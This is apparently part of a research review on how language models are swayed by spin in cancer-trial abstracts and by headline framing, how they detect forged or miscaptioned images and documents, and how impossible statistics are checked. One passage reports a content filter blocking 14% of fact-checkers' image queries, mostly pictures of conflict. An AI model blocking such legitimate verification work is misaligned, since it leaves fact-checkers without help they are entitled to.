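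Most framing outside the laboratory is looser than this. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. In one of Entman's examples, from opinion surveys about AIDS, a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Unlike "200 saved" and "400 die", the two questions cannot be derived from each other by logic.

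In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman distinguishes the two kinds of framing named in the title. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar point out that emphasis framing changes the content of a message, while equivalence framing changes only its presentation. Entman counts omissions as part of a frame, so his concept overlaps with selection.

### Spin in cancer-trial abstracts

Medical researchers use the word spin for reports that make a treatment look better than the results warrant. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three kinds. Researchers can misreport results, for instance by leaving out an unfavourable outcome. They can draw too favourable a conclusion from correctly reported results, or they can extend the findings to patients they did not study. The second kind is framing, while leaving out an outcome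 is selection.

The main experiment on language models is reported in *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It used 30 pairs of abstracts that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 study of human experts. One abstract in each pair came from a real cancer trial whose investigators had overstated the treatment's benefit, even though no primary outcome (the measure chosen as the main test of the treatment) had reached statistical significance. Boutron's group wrote a version without the spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the names of treatments with labels such as "treatment A".

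In one pair, which compares two drugs for advanced breast cancer, the versions differ roughly like this:

| Part of the abstract | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the cancer progressed | A was as effective as B | A was not more effective than B |
| Figures for that outcome | Hazard ratio 0.92, interval 0.74 to 1.14 | The same |
| Results found in only one version | How many patients benefited | Time to treatment failure; how many patients died |
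| Conclusion | A was at least as effective, and gives these patients another option | A was not more effective for these patients |

The hazard ratio compares how fast the cancer progressed on the two drugs. Its interval runs from a 26% lower rate of progression with A to a 14% higher rate, so the trial did not establish that the drugs were equal. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* lists this kind of claim, that treatments are equivalent because a result was non-significant, among the types of spin.

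This pair is also hard to classify as purely framing or selection. Rewording is enough to fix "as effective as", but the version with spin also omits that 35.4% of the patients on A had died, against 33.5% on B, and only adding those figures would fix that. In another pair, about a test for precancerous changes of the cervix, the version with spin highlights a favourable difference in a subgroup of women, while the version without it highlights the overall result, which showed no significant difference. So the experiment measures framing mixed with some selection, and even an ideal reader would not always give both versions the same score.

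Yun and colleagues gave the abstracts to 22 models and set them three tasks. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, several of Meta's Llama models and seven models specialised in medicine.

The models first classified abstracts by whether they contained spin. Their average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.97, followed by GPT-4o Mini with 0.85, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract. Medically trained models averaged 0.63, about the same as general models with openly available parameters.

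In a separate task, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The clinicians and researchers in the 2014 study, who answered the same question, rated a treatment 0.71 points higher on average when the abstract had spin. The models' average increase was 3.38 points, and every model's increase was larger than the experts', ranging from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recognised nearly all the spin when asked, but it still rated the treatments 2.50 points higher in the versions with spin.

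The experts also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigour and 0.38 points lower for importance when the abstract had spin, so some may have noticed the spin and held it against the investigators. Part of the gap between experts and models could come from how they use a rating scale, since a reader who avoids extreme scores will show smaller differences in all their ratings. The prompt also limited the models' output to a number, so they could not write out any reasoning about the figures first.

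For the last task, the models rewrote each abstract in language that a ten-year-old could follow. Three of them then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. The ratings were higher when the original abstract had spin, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The gaps were almost identical when the same three models rated the treatments from the original abstracts, so the rewriting seems to have removed very little of the spin.

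One trial tested whether giving patients information before chemotherapy reduced their distress. Given the version with spin, Llama 3 8B wrote that the information eased some specific worries but didn't do much for stress overall. Given the other version, it wrote that the information didn't really help, apart from easing some specific worries. The two summaries could lead readers to different decisions about whether to ask for the information. However, no human readers rated the summaries, and the models that did had already been swayed by spin.

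### Prompts that warn about spin

Yun and colleagues then tried three new prompts, in which they explained what spin is and told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract that contained it. When they also told the model correctly whether the abstract contained spin, the average gap in the benefit ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.94. When they gave it its own earlier verdict instead, the gap fell to 2.59. The gap fell furthest, to 1.14, when the model decided whether there was spin and rated the treatment in the same answer. With this last prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap fell to 0.87 and GPT-4o's to 0.90, close to that of the experts, who had not been warned about spin.

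Asking the model about spin worked better than telling it the right answer, which is a little odd, because if the improvement came from spotting spin, the correct label should have helped at least as much. The combined prompt also worked for models that were bad at spotting spin. It may have made models more sceptical in general, which would lower both ratings and narrow the gap between them near the bottom of the scale. In the cervical example, GPT-4o Mini's ratings fell from 7 to 4 for the version with spin, but also from 3 to 2 for the version without. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected, rating treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract had spin than when it didn't.

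The 30 pairs can't show how much of the improvement comes from blanket scepticism. None of the trials had succeeded on its primary outcome, so a model that gave low ratings regardless of the abstract would do well. Adding trials of treatments that clearly worked would show whether the warning lowers those ratings too.

The prompts also did less well on a larger and rougher set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. Average detection accuracy was 0.60 and the gap in benefit ratings was 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than human editors had. Correct labels reduced the gap to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. Asking for both answers at once helped somewhat, though less than it had on the cancer trials.

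### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026, so its figures describe systems that most people no longer use. The closest test on more recent models is in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026). They reversed the statements in 250 cancer trial abstracts about whether the trial had met its primary endpoint, and left nearly everything else unchanged. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, followed the edited text with an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99.

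This shows that the models read an explicit result correctly, even when it contradicts the real trial's outcome. It isn't evidence that they resist spin, because the edits changed the facts and not just the wording. The models were also asked whether the trial had met its endpoint, and a model can answer that correctly but still overestimate how well the treatment works.

An earlier study by the same group used this weakness to detect misleading conclusions. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, classify those 250 trials as successes or failures. They reasoned that if a model classifies a failed trial correctly from the whole abstract but incorrectly from the conclusion alone, the conclusion is probably misleading. With o1, the best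 of the three, this method flagged 10 trials. Six of the conclusions left out the primary endpoint, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed the primary endpoint with more favourable secondary ones. The other two weren't misleading, but they named the better treatment and o1 misidentified it as the new one.

The method needs only a reader who can be misled and a fuller text to check against, so it doesn't require a definition of spin. It would probably work less well with a model that had learned to distrust all conclusions.

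Abstracts can also mislead when nobody has spun them on purpose. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared one model's judgments of how strong a paper's main result was, based on different parts of the paper. In some fields, the model judged the result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where researchers usually put their reservations. The study used only one model and one publisher. Many AI tools can read only the abstract when the full article is behind a paywall.

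### Framing in the news

Unlike a trial abstract, which contains figures, a headline often gives readers nothing to check its wording against. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026), an audit of 902,111 French headlines from 2022 to 2025, opens with the example of a French newspaper, which can write that migrants "are arriving" or that they "are invading".

Sobhy measured each outlet's wording separately from its choice of stories. Across 25 outlets, those with unusual wording also tended to have an unusual mix of stories (correlation 0.74). But the broadcaster TF1 INFO worded its headlines distinctively while covering a fairly typical mix, and the newspaper JDD did the reverse. A measure that combined wording and selection would not show this difference.

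Sobhy had three models mark 10,000 headlines for devices such as emotionally loaded words, and used the majority answer to label the wording. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the newest from April 2026. Two people then labelled 499 headlines without seeing the models' answers. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

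| Device | Between the two people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded vocabulary | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Assigning blame | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Presenting something as a threat | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Rhetorical question | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The right-hand column leaves out the headlines with no agreed label, which are presumably the hardest. That may be why the models appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. The high scores for rhetorical questions mean little, because both people and models marked nearly every headline that had a question mark.

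The models also marked more framing than the people did. They marked 86% of the headlines that the people had marked as presenting a threat, but the people had marked only 42% of the headlines that the models marked this way. For loaded vocabulary and threats, the models' labels matched each other noticeably more closely than they matched the people's, so a majority vote among models would not remove their shared bias.

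Disagreement grows as the judgement becomes more moral. In *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), three models labelled how French headlines portrayed two political parties. All three agreed on 79.6% to 85.5% of the labels about behaviour, but on only 53.4% of the labels about moral judgement. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), human annotators couldn't agree whether persuasive language inside a quotation belonged to the journalist or to the person quoted, so the study excluded quoted speech.

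Some of this disagreement goes away with practice. For *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two researchers labelled 100 articles for seven frames and reached a kappa of 0.57. After discussing the articles they disagreed on and relabelling them separately, they reached 0.84. They may have raised the score by clearing up misunderstandings about the categories or by talking each other into a shared opinion. A model that matches such labels has learned to apply the coders' conventions, which other careful readers might not share.

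### Whether any wording is neutral

Sobhy defines loaded vocabulary as charged wording that a neutral paraphrase could replace without changing the core claim about the event. This definition assumes that a neutral paraphrase exists, which may be why loaded vocabulary had the lowest agreement between the two people. Entman raises the same difficulty about public opinion. If different frames produce different majorities, he argues, looking for the public's real opinion seems futile, because everyone would first have to agree on which frame was fairest.

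The objection applies to the trial abstracts too. The version "without spin" states that A "was not more effective than" B. Read literally, that also goes beyond the data, since the interval is consistent with A slowing the cancer by about a quarter. A company that sold A could fairly complain that the editors had replaced its slant with another.

Researchers can measure the effect of wording without finding a neutral version. Tversky and Kahneman compared people's answers to two wordings of the same facts, one using "saved" and the other "die", and did not have to decide which word was proper. Similarly, if a model rates a drug 7 after one wording and 3 after another wording of the same facts, at least one of the ratings depends on something other than the facts.

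Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, extended this idea from two wordings to a whole scale. They extracted the methods and results from 8,485 machine-learning papers and had a language model write 30 new abstracts for each one, in the style of characters ranging from a sleep-deprived PhD student to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. GPT-4o then compared abstracts of the same paper two at a time and picked the one that made the stronger claims. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such contests into scores. It gives each style a strength π, and the probability that style i beats style j is

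π_i ÷ (π_i + π_j)

A style with strength 3 therefore beats a style with strength 1 three times out of four. The original abstract gets a score from its contests with the 30 rewrites. None of these abstracts has to be neutral, because the scale shows only which ones make stronger claims than others.

GPT-4o's choices matched those of a majority of human judges in 88.4% of the comparisons that both made. When Qiu and colleagues instead asked a model to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10, most scores fell around 2 and 3, even when the model was given the methods and results. The comparisons produced scores that were much more spread out. Among papers with similar reviewers' ratings, each extra point of rhetorical strength on this comparison-based measure went with about 24 more citations. Reviewers' ratings had almost no relation to rhetorical strength, possibly because reviewers read the whole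 paper.

The method works only if the rewrites keep the same content, which is hard to guarantee when a model writes a quarter of a million of them. It also can't identify which wording the evidence supports. For a drug trial, the interval around the hazard ratio narrows the choice, and a sentence such as "the trial did not show a difference" fits that interval better than either version in the pair. For migrants who "arrive" or "invade", there may be no such figure. A model can also be consistent across wordings without using the evidence, for instance by rating every treatment 5.

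## Altered and miscaptioned images, recordings and documents

A slanted abstract still contains the trial's real figures. With a photograph, a recording or an old charter, the reader also has to ask whether the item is what it appears to be. Suppose a post presents a picture as yesterday's flood in some town. It could mislead in four ways:

| What someone did | What the file contains | What would expose it |
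|---|---|---|
| Retouched a real photograph of the flood by pasting in a floating car | Genuine pixels with a join | Traces around the car, or the original photograph |
| Invented the scene with an image generator | No genuine pixels | Traces of the generator, or a visit to the street |
| Put a false caption on a photograph of a flood in 2013 | Only genuine pixels | An earlier copy, or details that don't fit the town |
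| Cut a photograph of a large puddle so that the dry road on either side disappeared | Only genuine pixels | The full picture, or another view of the street |

A test for traces of tampering can detect the pasted car and the invented street, but not the false caption. The file is identical whether the caption is true or false, so the test gives the same result either way and its likelihood ratio is one. Cropping sometimes leaves a trace, such as odd proportions, but people often crop photographs for innocent reasons, and the trace doesn't show what was removed.

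Recordings work the same way. If a politician says "My opponents think we should close the hospital", a clip that starts at "we should" makes the politician seem to support the closure, even though the voice is real. Cutting selects part of a single item, and only the rest of the recording can correct the false impression.

False captions account for much of visual misinformation. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites a survey in which images taken out of context made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023.

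### How Lorenzo Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine

Historians were exposing forged documents long before digital images existed. Almost everyone accepted the Donation of Constantine as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it. In it, the fourth-century Roman emperor Constantine thanks Sylvester, the bishop of Rome, for curing his leprosy, and gives him and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces.

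In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery. Valla was secretary to a king who was fighting the pope over Italian territory, so he had a motive of his own. But his readers didn't have to trust him, since they could check his arguments. The best of these concern anachronisms, details that don't belong to the period. Set out in steps, the inference runs roughly as follows:

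1. The text presents itself as Constantine's own grant. If that is true, a Roman of the early fourth century wrote it about his own time.
2. Such a writer would have used the titles of his day and known basic facts about the empire.
3. The text lists "satraps" first among Constantine's nobles, but Roman officials had no such title. It treats Constantinople as the seat of a patriarch when the city did not yet have that name or a bishop. It describes the emperor's diadem as gold, though the real one was cloth.
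4. A writer several centuries later could easily have made these mistakes. By then crowns were metal, and Constantinople had long had a patriarch.
5. A copyist's slip might explain "satraps". It is harder to explain the diadem and the city that way.
6. Other records also count against the grant. Mints in the West went on striking coins for Constantine, and no historian of the time mentions a handover.

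These steps make it very likely that the text is much later than Constantine, but they don't identify the forger. Christopher Coleman, who translated Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* in 1922, summarises how later scholars narrowed down the document's origin. Many of its phrases are typical of the papal chancellery in the eighth century, and one passage closely resembles a letter that Pope Paul I sent in 757. Coleman thinks the document most probably dates from Paul's reign, from 757 to 767.

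Pearse (2001), an amateur who reviewed Valla's arguments one by one in *The Donation of Constantine*, finds the core sound but notes that one argument relied on another forged document. The historian Imre Boba adds that Valla was criticising a late, abridged and distorted version of the text. Whoever abridged it could have introduced some of its oddities, which is why the step about copyists matters.

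Finding an anachronism in a document is much stronger evidence of forgery than finding none is evidence that the document is genuine. Suppose that copying errors put an apparent anachronism into one in fifty genuine documents, and that half of all forgeries contain one. Finding an anachronism then multiplies the odds of forgery by 25, but finding none only cuts them roughly in half, because careful forgers avoid anachronisms.

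### Whether models can date or expose a document

Nobody seems to have given a model an unfamiliar forged document and scored its reasoning step by step. The Donation would make a poor test, because large models have surely read many times in pretraining that it is a forgery. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) found that this kind of familiarity greatly affects scores. Across five tests of historical skill, scores fell sharply as the tests moved from material that had leaked into training data to material that hadn't, and from multiple-choice questions to open ones.

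Researchers have tested some of the component skills. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 whether statements linking US presidents to events were chronologically possible, after checking that the models could give the correct dates. Accuracy stayed above 90% however many statements a model received at once, but fell when the question involved several overlapping lifetimes. The task resembles the third of Valla's steps without the hard part, which was noticing one wrong title in a long legal text. The models were given short statements and asked directly whether each was possible.

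Specialised networks can date writing by its style. DeepMind's Ithaca estimates when and where ancient Greek inscriptions were carved (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022, *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*). *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well language models imitate the writing of the past, also uses a network that predicts a passage's date. Such a network could detect the Donation of Constantine even with an error of a century, because the document was written some four centuries after its supposed date, but it would need to be far more precise to detect a letter forged only ten years after its supposed date.

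*Chronologic* also includes a detector that separates genuine period writing from language models' imitations with 88% accuracy. The paper advises against relying on it much, because it seems easy to evade by fine-tuning a model. Human readers can make the opposite mistake. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed Victorian excerpts to two humanities scholars, who each took about 40% of the genuine ones for machine-written.

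Forgers may also get better tools. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting alone doesn't make a modern model write convincingly like a historical person. It also examined a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, which therefore cannot use later words. A forger with a good model of this kind could avoid most of the slips that Valla relied on, although the coins would still be evidence against the forgery.

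### The questions a verifier asks about a photograph

Fact-checkers treat photographs much as historians treat charters. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *Image, Tell me your story!*, organise the work around five questions from a guide for journalists:

- Has anyone used the image before?
- Who took it or created it?
- When did they take it?
- Where?
- Why?

The verifier first asks whether the picture has been used before, because the answer often settles the other questions. A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture on the web, may turn up the original with its date and caption. If it doesn't, the verifier looks for landmarks, road signs, the angle of the sun or weather that matches historical records. Cameras often write the date into the file, but most social media platforms remove it. In one of the paper's examples, a picture posted as an Indian plane evacuating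 people from Kabul in 2021 was actually of an American plane in the Philippines in 2013.

To test models on these questions, Tonglet and colleagues built 5Pils, a dataset of 1,676 images, with answers, from fact-checking organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Their system searched the web for earlier copies of each image, excluding other fact-checks and anything published after the original fact-check, and passed the pages it found to a language model. The search found usable pages for only 66% of the images known to have earlier copies. The best system gave the exact date 7.6% of the time and the right year 19.8%.

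In a manual review of GPT-4's answers for 100 images, about 32% were at least partly correct, and in another 20% GPT-4 correctly reported that there wasn't enough information. It gave up in 10% of cases although the evidence was there, and relied on irrelevant evidence in 18%. OpenAI's content filter blocked 14%, mostly on pictures of conflict and violence, which are the kind fact-checkers need to verify. GPT-4 was also slightly worse at exact dates when it saw the picture along with the web pages than when it saw the pages alone.

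### Why false captions are easier to spot in benchmarks

Most researchers who study false captions skip these questions and ask only whether the caption fits the image. The usual benchmark is NewsCLIPpings, in which the false captions were made by pairing news photographs with captions from similar stories. Each caption appears twice, once with its own picture and once with another. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych compared several systems on it and on a set of 624 real images from 5Pils, each with one true and one false caption, so guessing would score 50% on either set. Their own system, COVE, first works out the image's true context and then compares the caption with it.

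| System | NewsCLIPpings | Fact-checked images |
|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% |
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% |
| COVE with Meta's Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| The same, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% |

Every system that had to find its own context dropped to nearly chance on the fact-checked images. The NewsCLIPpings photographs all come from news articles, so a search often finds the original with its caption. If the captions match word for word, the system doesn't need to make a judgement. The fact-checked images are lower in quality, come mostly from South Asia and East Africa, and have often passed through social media.

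The last row suggests that the hard part is finding the facts rather than comparing a caption with them. It probably overstates this a little, because GPT-4 had written the true captions from the same facts that the system then received. COVE scored 58.2% by rejecting 83% of the false captions but accepting only 33% of the true ones, which looks more like a strong bias towards rejection than an ability to tell them apart.

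Newer work confirms that context is hard to recover. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) considers pictures for which reverse image search finds nothing. Its system searches a collection of nearly 89,000 articles for relevant ones and gives the top three to a model. On photographs from the New York Times, this raised the share of exact places that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B got right from 26.7% to 34.8%, but the share of exact dates rose only from 2.3% to 4.1%. Exact dates are a strict standard and the model is small, but a checker needs the exact date when a false caption moves a photograph by a week.

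### Verdicts without evidence

The largest recent test, *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used models from this year. Each model received a picture without a caption and had to decide whether the situation it showed was factually supported. The test set had 1,527 images, some photographs and some generated. The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of how often a model accepts the supported images and how often it rejects the others. A second score counts an answer only if the verdict is right and the explanation gives sufficient grounds for it.

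| Model | Search tools | Balanced accuracy | Right verdict with sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 75.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yes | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 72.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training for the task | Yes | 79.1% | 52.3% |

Without tools, the models were right fairly often but could hardly ever justify their answers. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that can't search can cite only its memory, but a fact-checker can't publish a verdict without supporting evidence. With tools, even the best system gave a correct and well-supported answer only about half the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers and also helped train the small Qwen model, so the ranking at the top is less certain than the gap between the results with and without tools.

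Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, shows the same bias as in COVE. It rejected 96.5% of the unsupported images but accepted only 28.7% of the supported ones, and search tools barely changed either figure.

Wang and colleagues deliberately ignore how an image was made. They count a generated picture of an opening ceremony as supported if the ceremony took place as shown. This is a reasonable way to check what a picture conveys, but it leaves out part of the production process. A photograph of the ceremony is some evidence that it happened, while a generated picture gives no evidence beyond what its maker already knew.

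### How models learn to find manipulated regions

Traces in the file do matter for retouched and invented images, and several groups have trained multimodal models (language models that also take images) to find them. *FakeShield* (2024), an early example, learned from existing collections of tampered images, each with a mask that marks the changed area. GPT-4o supplied a description of the signs of tampering in each image, which was also used in training. One part of FakeShield judges whether an image is fake and explains why, and another marks the suspicious region.

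One problem for this approach is that multimodal models learn to process images mostly from captioned pictures, and a caption might mention a dog on a beach but never the pattern of noise in the sand. Such training does little to preserve the fine detail in which editing and generation leave traces. *Propose and Rectify* (2025) gives this explanation, and *Deep Residual Injection for Full-Spectrum Forensic Signal Perception* (2026) reports that a standard fine-tuning method had difficulty recovering the lost detail.

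Later systems therefore bring the detail back in other ways. *Propose and Rectify* follows the practice of human forensic experts, who first pick out suspicious areas and then examine them with specialised tools. *ForgeryVCR* (2026) turns statistical inconsistencies into images the model can look at. Its developers trained the model on worked examples of useful tool calls, then used reinforcement learning to reward calls that helped.

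Different generators also leave different traces, so a detector may learn those of the generators in its training set and miss the rest. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a review of work on fake faces, describes models that recognised fakes from their own architecture but struggled with unfamiliar generators. Compression can also remove traces, because JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and the traces are often in that detail. ForgeryVCR's developers report that it copes well with such processing. *Unlocking the Forgery Detection Potential of Vanilla MLLMs* (2025) likewise reports that a system called Foresee lost little accuracy in locating edits under noise and JPEG compression. In both cases the developers were testing their own system, and a picture that has passed through several apps and a screenshot may be harder to analyse.

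Checking the depicted facts avoids some of this fragility. Wang and colleagues' trained model had a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on images from the generator used for its training examples, and 78.8% and 69.7% on images from two generators that weren't used in training.

### Whether the explanations match the traces

A verifier can check an explanation such as "the shadow under the car falls the wrong way", so it is more useful than a bare score, provided that it describes something in the image. Often it doesn't. The Foresee study had GPT-5 grade several models' explanations of tampered images from 0 to 5:

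| Model | Accuracy | Detail | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.26 | 4.10 | 4.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 4.25 | 5.00 |
| FakeShield | 2.41 | 4.44 | 4.95 |

The explanations were fluent and detailed but mostly wrong. FakeShield's specialised training helped, but it still scored less than half marks for accuracy. Language models are imperfect graders, but GPT-5 did not favour its own explanations.

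*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) examined three detectors that explain their verdicts. One of them, LEGION, reported at least one flaw in every image, including real photographs, because its developers had trained it only on fakes. It also described flawed hands in images that had no hands. Recurring faults like these may come from the language models that wrote the training explanations, according to the paper. FakeShield's training has the same weakness, since GPT-4o wrote its descriptions. A model can learn from such descriptions how explanations of tampering are usually worded without learning to detect the tampering.

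A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, either. *Beyond Generation* compares some detectors to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. If all the fakes in a test share an irrelevant feature, such as their resolution, a model can score well by detecting that feature while giving a different reason in its explanation, such as unnatural skin.

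### Signed provenance records

Detectors infer an item's history after the fact, but the history can also be recorded as it happens. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains an open standard for this called Content Credentials. A camera that follows the standard gives each photograph a manifest, a record of how the file was made. The camera signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and editing software can add signed entries of its own. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that names the signer.

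A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key signed the statements about the file and that the signed content has not changed since. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust in those statements on the signer's identity. A trusted time-stamp lets a checker confirm, even years later, that the signer's certificate was valid and unrevoked at the time of signing.

The signature does not prove that a picture's caption is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of another photograph on a screen. If the signed record includes a date, a reader who checks it can tell that someone has reused an old flood picture. The record may also show that a picture was cropped, but not necessarily what was outside the frame. The keys can also fail. imgkey's *c2pa trust list*, an anonymous page, reports that a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera allowed people to forge manifests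 in 2025, and that the affected certificates then lost their trusted status.

A missing signature proves very little at present because adoption is voluntary, as C2PA points out, and platforms can strip the record when they process an upload. Suppose 5% of genuine news pictures and 1% of fakes have valid credentials. If a reader initially thinks a picture is as likely to be genuine as fake, finding valid credentials raises the probability that it is genuine to 83%, while finding none lowers it only to 49%.

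If 95% of genuine pictures arrived with credentials, a missing record would lower the probability that a picture is genuine to about 5%. As with the restaurant's empty window, an absence is informative only once nearly everyone with good news displays it. Even then, a platform that strips credentials from every upload would make genuine pictures look forged.

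## Impossible numbers and flawed study designs

A reader can sometimes detect mistaken or invented numbers in a study with simple arithmetic and no access to the data. To find flaws in how researchers ran the study, the reader has to examine the description of its methods.

### Two checks with a calculator

Suppose a paper reports that 25 people each answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and that the average answer was 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of answers gives 3.47. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) named this check after the "granularity-related inconsistency of means" it detects.

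A failed test shows that the reported numbers don't fit together, but not why. If six people skipped the question, the average may be right and the sample size wrong, because 66 ÷ 19 is 3.47. If each person answered three questions and the figure averages all 75 answers, nothing is wrong, because 260 ÷ 75 is also 3.47. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over this last possibility. A critic found impossible averages in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible.

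Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles. Only 71 had numbers they could test, and 36 of those contained at least one apparently impossible average. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and received enough to check nine. All nine contained errors, mostly from mundane causes such as misreported sample sizes, a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells, and figures copied incorrectly. The other 12 cases could have less innocent causes, since researchers with something to hide have a reason not to send their data.

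Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 25 answers, the average's two decimal places can take only 25 of the 100 possible values, so a randomly mistyped average fails three times out of four. With 100 answers or more, every value is possible and the test can't detect any errors. It also can't catch someone who invents 25 whole-number answers and averages them correctly. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that such checks were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model, including the tables. In papers by AI research agents, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a number may appear in the agent's results but refer to something other than what the paper says, so a check that only looks for the number will pass it.

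Confidence intervals allow a similar check. Suppose someone samples 2,400 customers and reports that 75% stayed with the company, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The interval is meant to allow for the luck of the draw in sampling. For a simple random sample of n people and a proportion p, its width is about

2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the formula gives a width of 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The reported interval is 0.06 points wide, which is nearly 60 times too narrow and would require a sample of about eight million customers. Real intervals are often wider than the formula gives, for instance because customers influence one another. A much narrower one needs a special explanation, such as that the 2,400 are nearly all the customers.

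### Four sources in a workplace chat

That interval comes from the main experiment on whether models check the numbers they rely on. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Pradhan and Goley gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a figure, then asked for a single estimate. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, whose developers publish its training stages. Developers have since released newer versions of most of them.

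In one scenario, investors discuss what share of a company's customers stay. The sources are a senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers, and an analyst on the team. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley varied which sources agreed with one another, and wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

| Version | What the analyst mentions in the investment scenario |
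|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model" and the estimate of 75% |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, and an interval of 72% to 78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, but an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% |
| Unsuitable method | Technical jargon that doesn't suit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same jargon and a measure of fit |

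The impossible numbers in the other scenarios are harder to spot. The advertising analyst reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the campaign had no effect) of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. Fourteen regions can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, so a test that compares the actual split with all the possible ones can't produce a p-value below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage measurements and clinical cases, but both are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

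To measure how far a model followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) ÷ (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure, and c is the average of the other sources' figures. Suppose the analyst gives 49% and the other sources give 85%, 82% and 80%, which average 82.3%. A model that answers 82.3% scores 0, one that answers 49% scores 1, and one that answers 65.7%, halfway between, scores 0.5. Because the chats have no true answer, no single score is right or wrong, and only the differences between versions are informative.

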